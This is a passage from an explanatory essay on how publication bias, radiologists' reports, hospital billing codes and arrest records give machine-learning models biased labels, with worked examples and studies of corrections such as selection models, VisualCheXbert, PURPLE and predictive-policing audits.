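The paper gives the example of psychologists' once widespread belief that using self-control temporarily depletes it. A large replication across many laboratories found little support for the idea, but a system that retrieved only the earlier papers could still recommend new treatments based on it. The replication is famous, though, so a model's training data may have included it. A quietly abandoned idea would be more dangerous, because no paper would report the evidence against it.

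Lee says the argument has not yet been validated empirically and proposes two tests. In the first, models would estimate the chance of success for each of 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, using the information available when the trial started. The second would add records of past successes, past failures or both to the prompt. Lee expects records of successes alone to make the predictions worse.

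The test would be fair only if the trials finished after the models' training data ended. Even then, a model's predictions might be too optimistic for other reasons, such as relying on a sponsor's hopeful description of its drug. Lee also makes the more informative suggestion that, if publication bias is to blame, models should be most overoptimistic in the medical fields where that bias is worst.

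### Registries and replications

A registry lists studies when they begin, so an analyst can count how many were never published. In the antidepressant example, dividing the 49 published positive trials and the 24 published negative ones by their publication rates, 0.98 and 0.48, recovers the original 50 of each. A developer could weight training examples the same way. But this corrects only for missing trials, and someone must first find out the results of the unpublished ones.

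Archives of null results would supply some of the missing studies, as shared records of failed reactions do in chemistry. Lee warns that these archives could add noise, because an experiment can fail when its method is flawed as well as when its hypothesis is wrong. Lee therefore proposes labelling each failure as a flawed method, a sound negative result or an unclear case. The archives would also be selective, since researchers would choose which failures were worth writing up.

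Replication outcomes are better labels, because someone repeats the study and records the result whether or not it matches the original. They are also expensive. The programme behind Tyner and colleagues' paper repeated 274 claims from 164 papers, according to the Center for Open Science, the US nonprofit that helped run it. All the original results were positive, so these labels can reveal false positives but not how many real effects researchers missed.

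The Center for Open Science also runs a competition to predict replications automatically. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that none of the ten teams in the first round beat a Brier score of 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. In the second round, with 130 new claims, the best model from each of the 15 teams beat that score.

Beating 0.25 is a low bar, because a constant forecast could do it if the replication rate was far from one half. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* also notes that the models were still too confident about claims that failed to replicate. This overconfidence is what one would expect from models trained on a literature that reports few failures, although poor calibration could have many other causes. Andrew Tyner told The New York Times in April 2026 that AI predictions of replication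 were "still not that impressive".

### Estimating what journals left out

When there is no registry or replication, researchers can use a selection model, which estimates an effect and the chance of publication together. Meta-analysts, who combine the results of many studies, developed these models to correct for publication bias.

Suppose a tutoring programme raises test scores by 1 point. A thousand studies each estimate the effect with a standard error of 1 point, so an estimate above 1.96 counts as significant. Journals publish every significant result and a tenth of the others:

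| | Studies | Average estimate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 169 | 2.49 | 169 |
| Not significant | 831 | 0.70 | 83 |
| All | 1,000 | 1.00 | 252 |

The published studies average 1.90 points, almost twice the true effect. An analyst who knew the publication rates could count each non-significant study ten times, which would bring the average back to 1.00.

Usually nobody knows the rates, but the published estimates contain a clue. Without selection, they would follow a smooth bell curve. In this example, about 55 studies have estimates between 1.76 and 1.96, and journals publish 5 or 6 of them. Another 46 or so fall between 1.96 and 2.16, and all of those appear. The model attributes the sudden jump at 1.96 to selective publication. If θ is the true effect and w is the chance that a non-significant result gets into print, the probability density of a published estimate x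 is

w(x) g(x − θ) / [P(significant) + w P(not significant)]

where g is the bell curve and w(x) is 1 for significant results and w for the rest. The denominator is the share of all studies that journals publish, here 0.169 + 0.1 × 0.831 = 0.252. A computer then searches for the θ and w that make the published estimates most likely.

P-hacking can bias this method's results. If researchers nudge estimates from just below 1.96 to just above it, the same jump appears even though no studies are missing. The model would then correct for hundreds of unpublished studies that don't exist.

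Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, applied a related method to papers that use machine learning to diagnose brain disorders. In these papers, larger studies tend to report lower accuracy, although more data should improve it. Publication bias can produce this pattern. If the true accuracy is 75% and only results above 80% get published, a small study with a standard error of 10 points has a 31% chance of exceeding 80% by luck, and those that do report 86% on average. A large study with a standard error of 1 point will almost never exceed 80%.

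Their model assumes that results below some threshold never appear. It also allows for overfitting, where researchers tune a model to their own test data, and assumes that this inflates accuracy most in small studies. They fitted it to published results to estimate the accuracy that unlimited data would allow, then compared the estimates with later large studies:

| Diagnosis from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in a later large study | Sample size |
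|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

The first two large studies fall within the estimated range. If the large autism study is right, the corrected estimate for autism was still 12 points too high. The method assumes that every study of a disorder follows the same learning curve, and differences in patients or scanners could make that assumption false.

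## Medical and police records as labels

Developers who train a model to read medical scans need a label for every image, and having doctors re-read hundreds of thousands of them would cost too much. Instead, they use existing hospital records, taking the label for a scan from the radiologist's report and the label for a disease from the code on the hospital's bill. Developers of crime-prediction tools similarly often treat an arrest as a crime. The people who made these records were trying to advise a doctor, get the hospital paid or start a prosecution, and they wrote down what those purposes required.

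### Labels from radiologists' reports

Three large public collections of chest X-rays are ChestX-ray14 (112,120 images from a US government hospital), CheXpert (224,316 from Stanford) and MIMIC-CXR (377,110 from a Boston hospital). Software labelled the images in all three by searching the radiologists' reports for common conditions. The CheXpert program, which also labelled MIMIC-CXR, marks each condition as positive, negative or uncertain, and leaves it blank if the radiologist didn't mention it. Developers usually convert blanks to negatives.

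A label can therefore be wrong because the radiologist left something out or because the software misread the report. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, had two radiologists look at 120 images from each of two collections, 20 for each of six labels. The table shows how often each radiologist agreed with the label:

| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
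|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Collapsed lung | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |
| All 120 images | 52%, 59% | 49%, 50% |

The labelling software caused most of these errors. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist disagreed with the label on 70 images, and the radiologist's view matched the original report on 64 of them. In one MIMIC-CXR case, the radiologist wrote that nothing suggested pneumonia, but the software labelled the image "pneumonia".

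The overall figures make the collections look worse than they are, because the sample had as many images of collapsed lungs as of healthy chests. Weighting each label by how common it is in the subsets Rafferty and Rajan used for their other experiments would raise average agreement to about 71% for MIMIC-CXR and 56% for CheXpert. They also treated the collections' "lung lesion" label as lung cancer, which would produce disagreements even if the software had read every report correctly. In about a fifth of cases, one radiologist accepted the label and the other rejected it.

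ChestX-ray14 was not part of this audit. Its reports are not public, so outsiders can't check whether its software read them correctly.

### What radiologists leave out

Five of the six labels in that audit were diseases, so it mostly caught false reports. Finding omissions requires checking for disease in images that aren't labelled with it. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) used 500 CheXpert studies. Five radiologists had examined the images and voted on each condition, and another had labelled the written reports without seeing the images, so neither set of labels came from software.

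| Condition | Visible on the image | Of these, missing from the report | In the report but not visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 151 | 101 (67%) | 15 |
| Partly collapsed lung tissue | 153 | 75 (49%) | 31 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 78 | 26 (33%) | 49 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 104 | 11 (11%) | 65 |

If we take the vote as the truth, the reporting probability c ranges from 33% for an enlarged heart to 89% for fluid around the lungs. These figures count every uncertain report as correct, so they are, if anything, too high.

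Radiologists leave things out because they are writing for a doctor who knows the patient. Someone in intensive care may have an X-ray every day, and there is no reason to mention an enlarged heart each time unless it has changed. Radiologists also leave out findings that don't matter for the patient's treatment. Other findings appear in the body of the report but not in the summary, the only part used for labelling. In at least one of the 500 cases, the radiologist missed the fluid.

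The radiologist's knowledge of the patient also explains many of the findings that appear only in reports. A radiologist who has seen last week's scan may write that the fluid has decreased, while someone who sees only today's image may not notice any. The vote could well be wrong in such cases, so it is an imperfect reference for judging the report.

What a report omits can also depend on what else the image shows. Jain and colleagues found that when a report mentioned partly collapsed lung tissue, the odds that the image showed tubes or other devices were 0.28 times as high as when it didn't. They suggest that many patients with devices are in intensive care, where radiologists have more urgent things to comment on. An image model trained on these reports could learn to treat a visible tube as a sign of healthy lung tissue.

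A model could also learn a hospital's reporting habits. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify which of four collections an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right.

### Retraining on better labels

To address this, Jain and colleagues built VisualCheXbert, which predicts from a report what a radiologist would see on the image. They trained an image model on CheXpert's labels and ran it on the MIMIC-CXR images. They then trained a language model to predict the image model's output from the text of each report, and used the radiologists' votes to convert its predictions into labels.

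The average F1 score against the votes rose from 0.54 with the CheXpert program to 0.68. The biggest gain, from 0.20 to 0.73, was for a widened central chest, but this is weak evidence about radiologists' omissions. The person labelling the reports had instructions to leave that condition blank after marking a more specific one, such as an enlarged heart. The widening was also visible in 253 of the 500 studies, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67.

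A much simpler correction, a logistic regression that predicted the radiologists' votes from the CheXpert program's labels, did nearly as well, scoring 0.65. Most of the improvement could therefore be achieved with a few hundred images that radiologists had examined directly.

In *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021), the same group retrained image models on CheXpert with the new labels. The average AUROC, weighted by how common each condition was, rose from 0.83 to 0.87. The gains were mainly in detecting partly collapsed lung tissue and a widened central chest, with none for fluid in or around the lungs. The test used the same 500 studies that had helped tune VisualCheXbert, which may have inflated the result. The labels still came from reports, so we don't know how much better a model would do if radiologists had labelled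 every training image directly.

For some conditions, reading the reports accurately may be enough to produce good labels. *Automated Labeling of German Chest X-Ray Radiology Reports using Deep Learning* (2023) compares models that detect collapsed lungs. The model trained on labels from rule-based software scored 0.858, while the one trained on labels from a language model scored 0.939, about the same as with manual labels (0.934). This makes sense if radiologists almost always report a collapsed lung. In Jain and colleagues' 500 studies, radiologists left only one collapsed lung out of their reports.

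### Billing codes and blood tests

Hospital coders usually assign diagnosis codes after the patient has gone home, so that the hospital can claim payment. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that the codes don't record when a condition began, and that some are for diseases the doctor only considered. Swiss coders record only diagnoses that used hospital resources, according to *Identifying diseases in claims data using a machine learning approach*. The doctor also has to name a diagnosis before a coder can record it. *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* compares German codes with a review of patients' charts, and separates cases where the doctor never named sepsis from cases where the doctor named it but nobody coded it.

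Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, compared codes with laboratory results at two children's hospitals, SickKids in Toronto and Stanford's in California. They chose seven conditions that a blood test defines. The table gives the percentage of admissions with each of five of them, counting any test result that was at least mildly abnormal:

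| Condition | Blood test, Toronto | Blood test, Stanford | Code, Toronto | Code, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 7.6 | 14.0 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| High potassium | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Anaemia | 35.8 | 46.4 | 1.6 | 17.2 |
| Low platelets | 11.9 | 15.6 | 0.3 | 8.7 |
| Low neutrophils | 8.2 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 3.2 |

The odds of high potassium were 1.3 times as high at Stanford as in Toronto when measured by blood tests, but 18 times as high when measured by diagnosis codes. A model trained on codes from both hospitals would learn to associate being treated at Stanford with a much higher risk of high potassium.

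Coders skipped even severe abnormalities, not only the mild ones they might reasonably leave out. Toronto had 810 admissions with severely high potassium but only 38 with a code for high potassium of any severity, so at least 95% of the severe cases had no code. At Stanford, at least 40% of the severe cases had no code. On average, about 20% of abnormal results had a code, and codes were rarely present when the tests were normal.

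Bad codes could still be useful if they ranked wards correctly. At Stanford they did so fairly well, and wards with more abnormal results tended to have more codes (rank correlation 0.51 to 0.87, depending on the condition). In Toronto the correlation was 0.01 to 0.36, so for some conditions the codes were almost no help in identifying the wards with the sickest children.

The blood tests also have gaps, because an untested child can't have an abnormal result. Toronto ran fewer tests per day, which could explain some of the remaining difference between the hospitals.

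More testing is one remedy. Wu, Dahlem and colleagues (2023), in *Collecting Data When Missingness Is Unknown*, propose that insurers and hospitals spend a limited budget on check-ups or laboratory tests for the patients whose missing diagnoses most affect a model's predictions. They treat diagnoses as model inputs, where gaps can do harm even if the labels are right. US agencies, for instance, have fuller health records for people on public insurance than for the privately insured. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, found that such gaps typically increase disparities between groups.

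### Comparing groups when most cases go undiagnosed

No blood test can detect intimate partner violence. Doctors diagnose perhaps a quarter of cases, and the share differs between racial groups, so comparing diagnosis rates can misidentify the group in which the violence is more common. *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) presents PURPLE, a method that estimates how much more common a condition is in one group than another without estimating how common it is in either.

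It adapts positive-unlabeled learning and makes three assumptions:

- Every diagnosis is correct.
- Within a group, every true case has the same chance of a diagnosis, c₁ in one group and c₂ in the other.
- Patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition, whichever group they belong to.

Under these assumptions, the chance of a diagnosis for a patient with symptoms x in group g is

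P(s=1|x, g) = p(x) × c_g

Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients in each group:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with injury pattern A, 40% of whom are victims | 200 | 500 |
| Patients with injury pattern B, 10% of whom are victims | 800 | 500 |
| True cases | 160 | 250 |
| Share of cases diagnosed | 50% | 20% |
| Diagnoses | 80 | 50 |

Group 1 has 80 diagnoses and group 2 has 50, so the condition looks more common in group 1. But among patients with symptom pattern A, doctors diagnosed 20% in group 1 and 8% in group 2, and among those with pattern B they diagnosed 5% and 2%. Group 1's rate is 2.5 times group 2's for both patterns. Since the method assumes that equal symptoms mean equal risk, it attributes this difference to doctors diagnosing the condition more readily in group 1. Multiplying group 2's 50 diagnoses by 2.5 corrects for this and gives 125, against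 80 in group 1. The method therefore estimates that the condition is 125/80 = 1.56 times as common in group 2, which matches the ratio of the true case numbers, 250 and 160. As with any single record, the case numbers themselves remain unknown.

Shanmugam and Pierson tested PURPLE on simulated data, then on the records of about 450,000 hospital visits to which they added a simulated disease. PURPLE estimated the true ratio much more accurately than existing methods, some of which gave estimates more than four times too high. But the disease they added depended on symptoms in the same way in every group, so these tests met the assumption PURPLE needs.

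The third assumption is the weakest. Doctors may be right to suspect violence more often in a woman than in a man with identical injuries, because women are more often victims. Shanmugam and Pierson argue that if the worse-affected group is also at higher risk given the same symptoms, PURPLE will underestimate the disparity but still identify the right group. The underestimate follows from the formula, but identifying the right group does not. Suppose that in the example, each injury pattern is twice as likely to mean violence in group 1, and that doctors there diagnose 25% of cases instead of 50%. The diagnoses are the same as before, so PURPLE again estimates that group 2 is worse affected, even though group 1 now has 320 victims and group 2 has 250.

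They studied intimate partner violence among women whom a hospital had admitted from its emergency department. They estimate that it was about twice as common among women listed as legally unmarried as among the others. It was also more common among patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) than among those on Medicare (mostly for people over 65), and more common among racial minorities. These results agree with earlier research, and the model passed two checks of how well it fitted the diagnoses. Neither check could detect the problem above, because it leaves the diagnoses unchanged. The "symptoms" were billing codes too, so a group whose injuries coders record less often would look safer than it is. The estimates also don't cover women who never reach a hospital.

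### Arrests and offences

An offence leads to an arrest only if the police learn of it, identify a suspect and decide to act. Victims report most burglaries they discover, but nobody involved in a drug sale is likely to call the police, so drug arrests depend heavily on where officers go. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a study that used phone movements to measure speeding. Drivers' chances of getting a ticket varied between neighbourhoods even after allowing for how often people sped there.

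Their paper is about a less obvious consequence, which is that giving a model more information can hurt when the label is an arrest and the aim is to predict crime. Developers usually assume it can't, because the model won't use what doesn't help.

In this invented example, two districts have 1,000 residents each. In both, 500 people commit an offence every year and 500 never do. Police arrest 60% of offenders in the heavily policed district and 20% in the other. Consider the people whom police did not arrest last year:

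| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested last year | 700 | 900 |
| Will offend this year | 200 (29%) | 400 (44%) |
| Will be arrested this year | 120 (17%) | 80 (9%) |

A clean record is better evidence of innocence where police catch most offenders, so people with clean records in the heavily policed district are less likely to offend than people with clean records elsewhere. They are still more likely to be arrested, because police there catch more of those who do offend. A model given the district will predict arrests better by assigning them a higher score, but will predict crime worse as a result. A model given only past arrests avoids this error.

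Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a feature is positively correlated with arrest and negatively correlated with offending among people who are alike on the other predictors. If the model's prediction is linear in that feature, leaving it out lowers the average squared error on offending. The same holds if the signs are reversed.

They tried this on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, predicting rearrest from age and past arrests, with and without an indicator for heavily policed areas. Nobody knows who went on to offend, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the indicator worked better if people in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, while including it worked better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The arrest data can't show which assumption is true.

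A health care example is stronger evidence because its data include a measure of the real target. Some US health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, and Black patients tend to have lower costs than equally sick white patients because they have less access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future costs, one using only current health and the other also using demographics and past costs. The simpler model picked more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases a year later, whatever the size of the programme. It also picked more Black patients. The data were a synthetic version of real records, used to protect patients' privacy.

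### Patrols that generate their own evidence

Arrest records can also become less accurate over time if police use them to decide where to patrol. Imagine two districts, North and South, that each have 100 drug offences a week. Officers learn of an offence only when a patrol comes across it, and there are ten patrols, each recording two offences a week. Because of past habits, the records start with 60 offences in North and 40 in South.

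| | North | South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 10 weeks, with patrols split 6 to 4 like the records | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| After 10 weeks, with 8 patrols sent to the district with more records | 220 | 80 | 73% |
| After 50 weeks of the same rule | 860 | 240 | 78% |

The original error persists if police assign patrols in proportion to recorded offences, and it grows if they concentrate patrols on the apparent hotspot. The error would grow even if South had 150 offences a week, because two patrols there would record six while eight patrols in North would record 16.

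In this example the correction is easy. Dividing each week's new records by the number of patrols gives two per patrol in both districts. Real police records are harder to correct because they mix what officers find with what the public reports, and the number of public reports doesn't rise in proportion to patrols.

### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac compared drug arrests with estimated drug use in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as in the rest of the city.

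They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. It predicts the crime rate in each grid square at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the square's usual rate and the sum runs over its past recorded crimes, at times tᵢ. Each crime raises the prediction by θω, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. For every day of 2011, Lum and Isaac noted which squares the algorithm would have picked for extra patrols. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same.

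In a second run, they assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime in the targeted squares by 20%, and fed the additional records back into the algorithm. The gap between the predicted rates for targeted and other squares widened over the year. This shows what the algorithm would do if patrols had that effect, but it isn't evidence that they do.

### Objections to the simulation

The most serious objection is that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, point out that most predictive policing systems use crimes that victims report, such as burglary, so any feedback would favour places where people call the police. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions.

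Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that they chose drug crime because a survey exists to compare it with, and that the public's willingness to report crime also varies between neighbourhoods. This variation is a good reason to expect some bias in burglary data, but it doesn't show that the bias is as large as in drug crime data. Nor does it show that the bias reinforces itself, because sending a patrol to a street does not obviously make residents report more burglaries.

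Another objection is that the survey estimates show where drug users live, while police records show where officers found drugs. Lum answers that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. The estimates also apply national patterns to local residents, so they would look fairly uniform across Oakland even if some neighbourhoods had unusually heavy use. Still, only an extreme concentration of drug use could account for a 200-fold difference in arrests.

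Brantingham and Mohler, who helped found PredPol, used data from a field trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Officers received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol. Each day, either the algorithm or a police analyst, selected at random, chose the areas using reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, and total arrests were the same or slightly lower on algorithm days.

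Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on days when the algorithm chose those areas. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, since the rate of arrests per recorded crime was no higher. In one division, that rate fell from 14.9% to 8.5%.

The trial is good evidence that this algorithm, given these crimes, was no more biased than the analysts. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether the arrests were fair to begin with. It also wasn't designed to detect slow feedback, because the two kinds of day alternated in the same divisions and added to the same crime records.

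They add that pessimism may be warranted for systems that forecast arrests or crimes where police have more discretion. Drug possession is an example. HRDAG notes that in 2016 the US National Institute of Justice was running a contest to predict where drug crimes would occur, using past police data.
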